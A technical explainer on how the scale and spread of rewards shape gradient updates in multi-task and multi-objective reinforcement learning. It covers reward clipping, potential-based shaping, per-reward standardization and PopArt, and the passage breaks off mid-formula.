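# Reward scale and variance in multi-task and multi-objective reinforcement learning

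## How the size and spread of rewards set the size of an update

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from numerical rewards instead of worked examples. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. Engineers often train one agent on many tasks, or on several rewards for the same behaviour, and the relative sizes of the rewards then affect what it learns in ways nobody chose. *Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets* (van Hasselt and Hessel, 2018) gives an example from Atari video games. A player of Pong receives −1, 0 or +1 at each step, while a player of Ms. Pac-Man can collect hundreds or thousands of points in one step. An agent that learns both games with the same network will tend to learn mostly Ms. Pac-Man, even though its higher scores don't make it the more important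 game, because larger rewards produce larger changes to the parameters.

### From a reward to a parameter change

The agent observes a state s, draws an action a from its policy π(a|s), which gives every action a probability, and receives a reward r. Because an action can bring rewards later, the agent tries to maximize the return, which is the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode: G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

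A value function v(s) is a learned prediction of the expected return from a state (some algorithms predict it from a state and an action). The algorithm can correct this prediction before the episode ends by comparing it with a target, which is the next reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state. The target minus the current prediction, r + γv(s′) − v(s), is the temporal-difference error, or TD error. If the prediction was 10, and the agent then receives a reward of 2 and arrives in a state with a prediction of 9, the TD error is 1 (with γ = 1), and the algorithm raises the earlier prediction a little.

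Policy-gradient methods update the policy by multiplying the gradient ∇ log π(a|s) by the advantage. The gradient has one entry for each network parameter and points in the direction that most increases the log-probability of the action taken. The advantage is how much the action's return exceeded the baseline for that state. With the value function as baseline, the simplest estimate of the advantage is G − v(s). *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) uses this estimate, so its policy update is proportional to (G − v(s)) ∇ log π(a|s). The same product appears in the training of language models, where the state is a prompt and the action is a whole answer.

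Multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies the return by 100, and the value function too once it has adjusted. The advantage therefore also grows by a factor of 100. The vector ∇ log π(a|s) contains no reward, so the policy update grows by the same factor. Hessel and colleagues point out that the value function's update is also linear in the scale of the returns, although in the lower layers of a value network the effect can approach the square of the scale.

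Adding a constant to every return has a different effect from multiplying every return by a constant. If every return from a state rises by 1,000, the value function absorbs the increase and the advantage is unchanged. The policy update therefore depends on the spread of the returns, not their level. Two rewards with the same range can differ in spread. A pass-or-fail score that is 0 half the time and 1 half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, whereas a graded score that stays between 0.55 and 0.65 has a standard deviation of at most 0.05. In *GoLongRL*, Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on nine kinds of long-document task, each with its own metric (exact match for retrieval, ranking quality for ordering, word overlap for summaries). They give the differing variances of those metrics as one reason why some tasks contribute disproportionate gradients.

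### Several tasks, or several rewards for one action

Multi-task learning trains one network on several environments or problem types, each with its own reward. Hessel and colleagues, for example, trained one network on 57 Atari games. One can treat these games as a single large environment whose state includes the number of the current game. A big enough network could in principle play every game as well as a specialist would, since the best move in Pong does not restrict the best move in Ms. Pac-Man. The conflict between games arises during learning, because their updates change the same parameters.

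Multi-objective learning trains one policy on several rewards that apply to the same actions and can conflict. A delivery robot might earn one reward for speed and another for saving its battery, and a larger network can't make the fastest route use the least power. The best such a learner can reach is a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. There are usually many such policies, and designers commonly choose among them by scalarization, which combines the rewards into one number, usually a weighted sum.

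In both settings the update is a weighted sum of component gradients:

g = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

Here wₖ is the weight the designer assigns to component k, and gₖ is the gradient that component would produce alone. In multi-task learning, the gradients come from different states, and how often the agent practises each task acts as a further weight. In multi-objective learning, the components share the vector ∇ log π(a|s) for any single action, so their advantages add as numbers, and the component gradients take different directions only after the algorithm averages over many actions. In both settings, each gₖ already carries the scale of its own reward, so equal weights do not give equal influence to a reward in the thousands and a reward of single points.

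### A gradient of length 100 beside a gradient of length 1

If two equally weighted components have perpendicular gradients of lengths 100 and 1, the sum of the gradients has length √(100² + 1²), or about 100.005, and lies about 0.6 degrees from the larger gradient and 89.4 degrees from the smaller. The update is therefore nearly the same as the one the larger component would produce alone.

Perpendicular gradients are a reasonable assumption for large networks. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science, logic and code, with a separate run for each task, then compared the parameter changes. The average cosine similarity between tasks was around 10⁻⁵, where 0 means exactly perpendicular. This makes the example plausible but does not prove that gradients are nearly perpendicular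 in a shared run, because the comparison used total changes from separate runs. When the researchers mixed the four tasks in a single run, the average gain over the starting model was 12.6 percent, compared with 24.9 percent when the model learned the tasks one after another. They suggest gradient imbalance as a possible cause of the gap but did not investigate it.

If two components' gradients are perpendicular and the learning rate is fixed, the component with the smaller gradient improves as fast as it would alone, because the step still contains the whole of its gradient. The larger gradient can still harm it in other ways, probably most often through the learning rate. Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, show that under plain gradient descent, multiplying one task's loss by a factor is equivalent to giving that task a separate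 learning rate. A component with a gradient 100 times too long therefore trains at 100 times the intended rate. To keep it stable, the engineer lowers the global rate, and the small component then learns very slowly. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) describes this sequence for a language model whose gradients on arithmetic were up to 5.7 times as long as those on the other tasks.

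Gradient clipping, a common safeguard that shortens the total gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit, shrinks the small component's step when a large component pushes the total over that limit. With a limit of 1, the algorithm multiplies the sum in the example by roughly 0.01, which keeps the ratio at 100 to 1 but reduces the large component's step to length 1 and the small component's to 0.01. Without the large component, the small gradient would have met the limit exactly and kept its full length of 1.

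If the angle between the two gradients exceeds 90.6 degrees, the combined step lowers performance on the small component, to first order, because the large gradient lowers it by more than the small gradient raises it. With gradients of equal length, the combined step would improve both components unless the gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions.

In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) trained one agent on nine simulated humanoid locomotion tasks with the usual squared-error loss for its value function. The size of the loss, the length of the gradients and the randomness of the policy all differed substantially between tasks. The researchers call this "implicit task prioritization" because tasks with higher rewards produce larger TD errors, which produce stronger gradients.

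### Noise that averages to zero

The problems described so far affect the expected update, which is the average over all the experience the agent might collect. More data doesn't fix them, because a larger sample only gives a more accurate estimate of a sum in which some components outweigh others. High variance is a separate problem, because a component that has no effect on the expected update can still add enough noise to the sampled updates to hide every other component.

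Suppose two equally likely actions have true advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. Now add a second reward that does not depend on the action, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 50. The expected update stays the same, but in a single sample the noise is typically a hundred times as large as the advantage. If the noise is normally distributed, the sampled advantage has the correct sign only about 50.4 percent of the time.

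Averaging reduces the noise slowly. With a standard deviation of 50 per sample, the standard error of a mean over N independent samples is 50/√N, so estimating one action's mean with a standard error of 1 takes 2,500 samples. To estimate the difference between two actions' means with the same standard error, the agent needs 5,000 samples of each. Even then, the standard error is as large as the difference the agent is trying to detect.

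Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, analyze the general case of rewards that depend partly on influences the agent can't control, which they call exogenous. In their example, an agent adjusts the settings of a mobile phone network and receives a penalty for each user with low bandwidth. Much of that penalty depends on the number of customers using the network, their locations and the effect of weather on the signal, none of which the agent controls. The authors prove that when the reward is the sum of an exogenous part and a part that responds to actions, any policy that is optimal for the second part alone is also optimal for the sum. The agent must still run many trials to average out the exogenous part.

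Their bound, from Chebyshev's inequality, shows that N ≥ Var(G)/(δε²) trials are enough to keep the error in an estimated return within ε, with a probability of failure no greater than δ. For the noise in the example, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this gives 50,000 trials. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution (a normal approximation gives about 9,600), but both figures grow in proportion to the variance.

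Dietterich and colleagues show that removing an irrelevant reward does not always speed up learning. Removal lowers their bound only if the variance of the exogenous return exceeds minus twice its covariance with the return that the agent can influence. If the two returns move strongly in opposite directions, the exogenous one cancels some of the other's variation, and removing it leaves a noisier signal. When the exogenous reward has a mean of zero in every state, as in the example above, the condition holds and removal helps.

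Using a value function as a baseline partly solves the problem, because the algorithm subtracts the part of the return that the value function can predict given the state. If the state shows that the phone network is busy today, a good value function already accounts for the penalty. The baseline can't remove the effect of unpredictable events that come after the action. The problem may be widespread. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) starts from the premise that in many practical systems, the parts of the state that the agent can't influence account for most of the randomness.

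Large scale and high variance often occur together, because multiplying a reward by 100 also multiplies the standard deviation of its gradient by 100. They need different remedies, however, since a larger batch reduces the noise but leaves the expected update just as heavily weighted toward the larger rewards.

### Scale, sparsity and competence

Hessel and colleagues attribute the unequal updates in multi-task learning to the scale of the rewards, their sparsity, and the agent's competence. Pong and Ms. Pac-Man differ in reward scale because of their scoring rules.

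Sparsity, or how rarely rewards arrive, changes the size of returns even when every reward is the same size. Suppose every reward in two games is exactly 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that scores at every step in the first game has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while an agent that scores once in a hundred steps in the second has an average return of 1. Equalizing individual rewards therefore doesn't equalize the returns, which the value function has to predict and the policy's update depends on.

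The rewards an agent collects depend on its skill. A skilled player survives longer than a beginner and reaches parts of the game where it can score more. Hessel and colleagues tracked a running mean of the returns for each game in their Atari runs with unmodified scores. The mean passed 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never exceeded 15 in Bowling. In Crazy Climber and Q*bert, the running statistics also changed by several orders of magnitude during training.

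Rewards also become less sparse as the agent learns. An agent that at first finds a reward by chance once an hour might find it every minute once it has learned how. No single constant, chosen from the scoring rules before training, can therefore scale the rewards suitably both early and late in training. The imbalance between tasks may also grow, because a task on which the agent improves early yields larger returns and so larger updates, which, other things being equal, give that task a still larger share of the learning.

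Gradients can shrink as a model improves. In the language-model runs of *Imbalanced Gradients*, gradient lengths fell on every task during training. Rewards in those runs have a ceiling, and once a model answers nearly every question correctly, its scores vary little. Whether gradients grow or shrink, the balance between components can differ greatly between the start and end of training.

### What Adam cancels and what it leaves

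Most neural networks are trained with an adaptive optimizer, an algorithm that chooses a separate step size for each parameter from the history of that parameter's gradient. The best known is Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014). For each parameter, it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and it moves the parameter by α·m/√v, where α is the learning rate. (A tiny constant, epsilon, in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If every gradient grows by a factor c, then m and √v both grow by c, and their ratio stays the same. Multiplying the reward by 100 therefore makes almost no difference to Adam's steps when a single agent trains on a single reward.

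Adam corrects for a scale factor common to all components. However, the usual implementation adds the component gradients before passing the sum to Adam, so how much Adam can correct the ratio between them depends on which parts of the network each gradient affects.

A two-parameter network shows that Adam can remove an imbalance between gradients that use separate parameters but can fail to do so when they share parameters. Suppose the large gradient is (100, 0) and the small one is (0, 1). Adam's first step depends only on the sign of each entry in their sum, so it moves both parameters equally far and removes the imbalance. If both gradients are rotated by 45 degrees, they become roughly (70.7, 70.7) and (−0.7, 0.7). They are still perpendicular and their lengths are still 100 and 1, but each now involves both parameters. Their sum is (70.0, 71.4). Both entries are positive, so Adam's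 first step runs exactly along the large gradient. The small gradient tilts the plain sum by 0.6 degrees but has no effect on Adam's first step.

Elich and colleagues prove the general version for networks with shared lower layers and a separate output head for each task. Adam cancels any constant factor on a task's loss within that task's head, which receives only that task's gradient, but not in the shared layers. Giving each task its own Adam, with its own running averages, restores the cancellation everywhere but requires extra computation that grows with the number of tasks. It also cancels weights that designers set on purpose, such as a weight of 5 on an important loss, unless they apply them after Adam's division.

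Like the theorem, the clearest measurement comes from supervised learning. In *AdaTask*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2022) built two artificial regression tasks, with most coefficients about ten times as large in the second as in the first, and trained a four-layer network on both with RMSProp, an adaptive optimizer closely related to Adam. For each shared parameter, they computed each task's share of the accumulated squared updates. The second task supplied more than 80 percent for nearly all shared parameters. This is a fairly weak test of dominance, because the updates are squared and a twofold difference in their size is enough to produce an 80 percent share. The measure does reflect a real difference between the tasks, though. When they added strong noise to the 1 percent of parameters that the second task dominated most, the loss rose by 175 percent on that task and by 3 percent on the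 other. The step size in the shared layers also settled close to the one the second task would have had by itself, which leaves the first task with a much smaller step than it would receive alone.

Gradient noise also affects Adam's step size. Kingma and Ba call m/√v a signal-to-noise ratio and consider it desirable for steps to be smaller under uncertainty. *Dissecting Adam* (2017) likewise describes the gradient's sign as setting the direction of each parameter's update and its relative variance as setting the distance. Smaller steps under uncertainty are sensible for a single objective, but when rewards are summed, the variance of one shortens the steps for all of them. If a shared parameter receives a steady gradient of 1 from one reward and noise with a standard deviation of 50 from another, √v settles near 50, and the parameter moves in the useful direction at an average of about a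 fiftieth of the nominal step size.

Hessel and colleagues trained a baseline reinforcement learning agent to play all 57 Atari games with one network. An automatic search tuned its learning rate, its limit on the total gradient length and its optimizer's epsilon. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player, the agent's median score across the games was 59.7 percent with every reward clipped to a small range and 0.3 percent with the original rewards. Competition between games may not explain the whole drop, since very large rewards can also make a single game harder to learn. Still, the search found no settings of the gradient limit and the optimizer, the two standard safeguards, that made up for the difference in scale.

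## When rescaling a reward changes which policy is best

A remedy for unequal updates can speed up learning but also change which policy is best. Clipping the rewards greatly improved the Atari agent of Hessel and colleagues, but the policy that collects the most clipped reward may not score the most points. If the policy with the highest expected return under the new rewards also has the highest expected return under the old ones, rescaling affects only how quickly and reliably the agent finds that policy. Otherwise, the engineer has changed the goal, perhaps without noticing.

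### Changes that preserve the best policy

Multiplying every reward in a task by the same positive constant does not change which policy is best, because it multiplies every policy's expected return by that constant and so preserves their ranking. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that this holds however the environment moves from one state to the next.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that a second kind of change also passes. In potential-based shaping, the designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to every state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode, each intermediate potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives what remains after N steps:

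G′ = G + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent has no influence over the starting state s₀. If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero, and every policy's return from a given start shifts by the same amount. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the rewards may make an inferior policy look best. Nonlinear changes such as clipping are therefore not guaranteed in general to preserve the best policy, although they may do no harm in a particular game.

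Knowing the transition probabilities is one such extra assumption, and it allows a change to the reward that affects variance. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines S′-redistribution as any change that keeps the average reward over the possible next states the same. If an action gives a reward of 100 when it leads to a rare state (probability 0.01) and 0 otherwise, a designer could instead give a reward of 1 every time. This would remove that source of noise without changing any policy's expected return.

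In tasks that end, shaping can change which policy is best because the agent's actions determine where the episode stops. Grześ gives an example with two end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, entering the first is worth 1,000γ and entering the second is worth 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops removes the problem.

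These guarantees cover only the policy that maximizes expected return. Many algorithms also give the agent a bonus for keeping its actions random. This bonus is in effect another reward component, so rescaling the task reward while the bonus stays the same changes the trade-off between them. In a one-step decision, the best policy with such a bonus is the one Skalse and colleagues call Boltzmann-rational. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's advantage and β is a fixed constant. If two actions' advantages differ by 1 and β is 1, the agent takes the better action 73 percent of the time. If the reward is then multiplied by ten, it takes that action more than 99.99 percent of the time.

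### Subtracting a constant from rewards and from advantages

Standardizing a reward means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and the subtraction can change the best policy even though the division can't. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step it stays upright, and the episode ends when it falls. The mean reward is 1, so subtracting it turns every reward into 0 and the robot has no reason to keep its balance. Subtracting 2 instead turns every reward into −1, and the best policy is to fall immediately.

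Subtracting c from every reward lowers the return of an N-step episode by c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ), or by cN if γ is 1. The reduction therefore depends on N, which can vary between policies if some end the episode early. In a discounted task that never ends, the reduction is c/(1 − γ) for every policy, so their ranking stays the same. The episodic formula for γ < 1 is the one Grześ derived, with the potential set to c/(1 − γ) in every state, including the last, where it should be zero.

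An offset, a constant added to every reward, is easy to overlook because it doesn't change the variance of the rewards. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) also note in *Return-based Scaling* that predicting the return then requires estimating how long the episode will last. With a large enough offset, the network mostly has to learn how much time remains.

Subtracting a baseline from the return when computing the advantage is safe. If b(s) is the baseline, its contribution to the expected policy update in state s is

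Σₐ π(a|s) b(s) ∇ log π(a|s) = b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of the actions always add up to 1. The algorithm subtracts the same number whichever action the agent took, whereas a reward offset accumulates over all the steps that follow the action. For a language model that receives a single reward per answer, the two operations coincide: every episode contains exactly one reward, so an offset can't favour longer or shorter answers.

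### Separate tasks and shared actions

When one agent learns several tasks, normalization typically multiplies each task's rewards by a different constant, which changes the tasks' weights in the sum the agent maximizes. If the agent can tell the tasks apart and its network is large enough to represent the best policy for each, the new weights don't affect the final result, because the agent maximizes the sum by maximizing every term. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) makes a version of this argument for supervised learning. In a wide enough network, the Pareto front, the set of all Pareto-optimal outcomes, shrinks to a single point, and minimizing the weighted sum of losses reaches that point with any positive weights.

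In a smaller network, the tasks share limited capacity, and the task weights determine which ones the network learns less well. In the extreme case, an agent can't tell two tasks apart and must act the same way in both. If one task gives a reward of 1 for turning left and the other gives 1.5 for turning right, and the agent meets them equally often, it should turn right. Recording the first task's rewards in units a hundred times smaller changes the 1 to 100, which makes the agent turn left. Most real systems probably lie between this extreme and a network with enough capacity for every task, and it is hard to know in advance whether a network has capacity to spare.

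Extra capacity doesn't help when several rewards apply to the same action. Suppose the delivery robot has two routes. The hill route scores 10 for speed and 0 for saving the battery, while the flat route scores 4 for speed and 1 for battery. With weights w₁ for speed and w₂ for battery, the hill route has a weighted total of 10w₁ and the flat route 4w₁ + w₂. The robot should therefore take the hill route if w₂ is less than 6w₁ and the flat route if w₂ is greater.

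This threshold is typical of weighted sums. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes how each policy's combined value is a linear function of the weights, so the value of the best policy, plotted against the weights, forms a surface of flat pieces. The best policy is the same throughout each piece. A modest rescaling may therefore leave the robot's choice unchanged even though a slightly larger one could reverse it.

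Some policies are never the best choice, however the rewards are rescaled. Suppose a valley route scores 6 for speed and 0.5 for battery. If the robot must always take the same route, this one is Pareto-optimal, since neither of the others beats it on both scores, yet no weights make it the best choice. At the 6-to-1 ratio, where the others tie at 10, its weighted total is 9. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) distinguishes the Pareto front from the convex hull, which contains only the policies that are best for some set of weights. Normalizing the rewards before adding them can change which policy on the convex hull the learner chooses, but it can't make a policy outside the hull the best choice.

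### The effective weight of a standardized reward

Suppose an algorithm standardizes each reward rₖ separately, using its mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ, and then adds the results with the designer's stated weights wₖ. The sum is

Σₖ wₖ(rₖ − μₖ)/σₖ = Σₖ (wₖ/σₖ) rₖ − Σₖ wₖμₖ/σₖ

The last term is the same for every action and acts as a baseline. The rest is a weighted sum of the original rewards in which component k has the effective weight wₖ/σₖ. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for policy gradients. If the means and standard deviations are treated as constants, the expected update is proportional to the gradient of Σₖ (wₖ/σₖ)Jₖ, where Jₖ is the expected value of reward k under the current policy.

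The hill route scores 10 for speed and 0 for battery, and the flat route scores 4 and 1. With stated weights of 1 and 1, the hill route has the higher total, 10 to 5. If the routes are taken equally often, the speed scores have a standard deviation of 3 and the battery scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, so standardizing them makes the effective weights 1/3 for speed and 2 for battery. The battery weight is then 6 times the speed weight, which is the threshold at which the two routes tie. The standardized speed and battery scores are +1 and −1 for the hill route and −1 and +1 for the flat route, so both totals are zero.

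The same tie occurs whenever two actions conflict on two equally weighted rewards, whatever their scores and however often the agent takes each one. If the routes differ by Δ on some reward and the robot takes the hill route with probability p, the standard deviation of that reward is |Δ|√(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it removes |Δ| and leaves a factor that is the same for every reward. The hill route would therefore still tie if its speed score were 1,000. If the weights differ at all, the action that scores better on the more heavily weighted reward wins, however small its advantage in the original units.

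Adding an action that the robot should never choose can break the tie. Suppose a blocked route scores 0 on both rewards and the robot tries all three routes equally often. The standard deviations become 4.11 for speed and 0.47 for battery, so the ratio of the effective weights rises to 8.7 and the flat route scores higher. The preference for the flat route therefore depends on how often the robot tries the blocked one, and it fades as the robot learns to avoid the blocked route.

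Normalizing the sum of the rewards doesn't have this effect. *CorrGRPO* (2026) analyzes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt, adds up each answer's rewards and standardizes the totals within the group. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the size of the update but keeps the relative weights of the rewards, so the hill route would still be best. Normalizing each reward separately can also create a preference between answers with the same total reward. *BalCapRL* (2026) shows that such answers generally receive different advantages.

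### Weights that move during training

A reward's standard deviation depends on the current policy, so dividing by it makes the effective weights change as the policy does. A pass-or-fail reward with success probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). If the designer keeps the stated weight at 1, the effective weight still rises from 2 when the agent succeeds half the time to about 10 when it succeeds 99 percent of the time.

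Each update may then follow the gradient of a different weighted sum. If training settles, it settles at a policy where the component gradients sum to zero under the weights measured at that policy, and nobody knows those weights in advance. The updates may not be the gradient of any single function. Suppose one parameter of the policy raises the average of a reward, and another only makes that reward more variable. The update to the first parameter depends on the second through σₖ, but the update to the second does not depend on the first. No function has such a gradient, because its mixed second derivatives would have to be equal.

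Measuring the standard deviations once and then keeping them fixed avoids the drift, but it also prevents the weights from adapting to later changes in scale. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) sets its initial weights this way, using standard deviations from about 5 percent of the training set.

When statistics are computed separately for each prompt, the effective weight also varies by prompt, becoming wₖ/σₖ(x) for prompt x. Olaleye and colleagues observe that a reward then counts for more on prompts where it varies little. Their implementation adds 0.0001 to the denominator, which limits the effective weight to 10,000 times the stated one. If a reward is the same for every answer in the group, it contributes nothing.

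### A rare penalty

Changes in the weights matter most for rewards that penalize rare failures. Suppose a reward component is −100 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If failures occur with probability p, its standard deviation is 100√(p(1 − p)). The table compares this penalty with a penalty of 10, each with a stated weight of 1.

| Penalty | Probability | Standard deviation | Effective weight | One failure, in standard deviations below the mean |
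|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 9.95 | 0.10 | 9.95 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.0 | 9.95 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 10 | 100 |

The effective weight rises tenfold as failures become a hundred times rarer. If the agent's other reward keeps a standard deviation of 1, avoiding one failure is worth about 10 units of that reward at first and 100 units later. This increase comes from a statistic that the designer did not set, and it makes the agent give up more and more of the other reward to avoid the last few failures. A designer who cares a great deal about safety might still welcome that. The increase also makes learning noisier, because a single failure now enters the update at a hundred standard deviations.

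When two failures are equally likely, normalization makes a penalty of 100 identical to a penalty of 10. If the designer chose 100 because that failure was ten times as bad, the normalized reward no longer reflects the difference.

The weight rises only when the statistics come from a large sample or a long running average. In a group of four answers with one failure, a penalty of 100 gives the component a standard deviation of 50 (with the usual correction for small samples), however rare failures are overall, and groups without a failure contribute nothing. Olaleye and colleagues note that a reward of 0 or 1 in groups of four can only have a standard deviation of 0, 0.50 or 0.58, so per-group normalization mainly reweights rewards that take many values. It still removes the size of the penalty, because a penalty of 10 gives a standard deviation of 5 and the failed answer gets a normalized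 score of −1.5 in both cases.

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) observed this loss of scale while using GRPO to train language models as agents in simulated environments, including a text version of household chores. Wang added a reward for improvements in the agent's predictions of its next observation, with a coefficient λ that kept the total of this reward below 0.1 per episode, compared with 10 for completing the task. GRPO standardizes the summed reward, which should preserve the ratio between the two. But when every attempt in a group failed, the task reward was constant and most of the remaining variation came from the prediction reward, so dividing by the standard deviation cancelled λ.

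Over a tenfold range of λ, the largest advantages in the three runs were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, with no trend. The agents' predictions became almost perfect, but their final success rates were 1 percent or less. Removing the division by the standard deviation returned performance to the level of an agent with no prediction reward. The prediction reward looks like potential-based shaping, but the shaping theorem doesn't cover it because the potential depends on the agent's own predictions. These results come from one independent researcher's preprint, although the cancellation of λ follows from the algebra whenever the small reward supplies nearly all of a group's variation.

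### Units or importance

Whether losing the original magnitudes is a fault depends on what they meant. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) treats magnitude largely as a result of the choice of units. It describes normalization as a way to separate a component's natural size from its importance, which is useful when the components are, for example, readings from different kinds of sensor. If an engineer switches a distance reward from metres to millimetres, the raw sum gives it a thousand times more weight, but the standardized sum stays the same, as the engineer surely wants.

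Within one Atari game, however, the relative sizes of the rewards help define the goal. Eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points, and a player who values that the same as a much smaller reward is pursuing a different goal. The same researchers criticize reward clipping for this reason. Dividing all of a game's rewards by one constant preserves their ratios, so in multi-task learning an engineer can often remove differences in scale between games without changing the goal within each game.

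When the same action receives several rewards, normalizing each one separately removes the ratios between them. Olaleye and colleagues argue that the right method depends on what the stated weights apply to. If they apply to the original rewards, the goal is Σₖ wₖJₖ, and dividing each component by its own standard deviation changes that goal. A designer who thinks the original scales are arbitrary can normalize first and then state the importance of each reward separately. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* does this by doubling the weight of its topic reward after dividing by the standard deviation. One standard deviation of topic quality then counts twice as much as one standard deviation of length control, but the rate of exchange between the original scores is fixed only while both standard deviations stay the same.

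Weights can also fail to set the priority among objectives for reasons unrelated to the rewards' units. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalizes each reward separately and finds that when one objective is much easier than the others, training often optimizes mainly that objective, regardless of the weights.

Rescaling a reward can change how much it matters or only its units, and no formula can distinguish the two from the reward numbers. Doubling a fine to deter an offence and restating it in a currency worth half as much both multiply the number by 2, so a rule that computes its scale from the rewards alone will undo both.

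## Clipped rewards and PopArt target normalization, 2013–2016

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN (deep Q-network) to play seven Atari games from screen pixels. They trained a separate network for each game but wanted to use the same learning rate and other settings for all seven, which was difficult because the games' scoring scales differed. During training, they therefore changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, and left zeros unchanged. They still evaluated the agents on the real scores.

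Reward clipping replaces every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and leaves rewards of 0 unchanged. Later versions of DQN limit each reward to the range from −1 to 1, which has the same effect because Atari scores are whole numbers, as *A Deep Learning Approach for Joint Video Frame and Reward Prediction* (2016) notes.

### Why clipping makes learning easier

DQN's network outputs one number for each action, Q(s, a), which predicts the return from taking action a in state s. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value and sometimes takes a random one to explore. To train the network, the algorithm compares Q(s, a) with the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions in the next state. The update is proportional to the difference, called the TD error.

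Clipping rewards to at most 1 limits the return to 100 when the discount factor is 0.99, so the targets have the same upper limit in every game. Without clipping, this limit would vary widely. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) gives maximum scores from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. Later versions of DQN also clipped the TD error to between −1 and 1, which prevents one very bad prediction from causing a huge update.

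Clipping can help even when there is only one task. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) examines two simulated control problems, Pendubot and Franka, with a reward that includes a squared-velocity term. Rare moments of high speed produced extreme returns, which had a large effect on the value function's training because it minimizes squared error. Capping the velocity term reduced the value function's error, restored much of the performance in settings where the uncapped reward had failed, and did no harm where it had worked. The performance comparison used five random seeds, but the value error measurements used only one.

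### Counting rewards instead of adding them

When Mnih and colleagues introduced clipping, they acknowledged that it could hurt performance because the agent can't distinguish a large reward from a small one. An agent that maximizes clipped rewards learns to score often, regardless of how many points it earns.

In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost is worth between 200 and 1,600. Suppose a player can eat twelve pellets or catch a 1,600-point ghost in the same time. The pellets are worth only 120 points, but clipping reduces each of these rewards to 1, so the agent receives 12 for the pellets and 1 for the ghost. Van Hasselt and Hessel report that agents trained with clipping ate only pellets and never chased ghosts. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, describes clipped rewards as partially observable because rewards of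 1 and 1,000 look the same to the agent even though they may come from very different game states.

Clipping can change which policy is best, but not in a game where every nonzero reward has the same size, because there it only divides all the rewards by that size. In Pong, rewards are already −1, 0 or 1, so clipping has no effect.

Van Hasselt and colleagues consider clipping a good heuristic for Atari, but object that it relies on knowing that an agent that scores often in these games usually scores well. Clipping could be disastrous in other domains. A trading program that makes ten profits of $1 and one loss of $1,000 has lost $990, but its clipped rewards add up to +9.

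Clipping is still used. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains Atari agents on clipped rewards and reports their unclipped scores, as Mnih and colleagues did in 2013.

### Standardizing the target instead of the reward

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed PopArt in 2016 as a way to train on the real scores. The name abbreviates "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". PopArt leaves the rewards alone and standardizes the targets that the value network learns to predict. In the simplest case, with a single output, the prediction for an input x is

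f(x) = σ(w·h(x) + b) + μ

Here h(x) is the output of the last hidden layer, and w and b are the weights and bias of the final layer. The expression in brackets is the normalized prediction, which gradient descent trains. The running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets convert it back to the original units.

When a new target Y arrives, the algorithm updates the running mean μ and the running second moment ν, which is an average of the squared targets, and then computes the new standard deviation:

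μ′ = (1 − β)μ + βY

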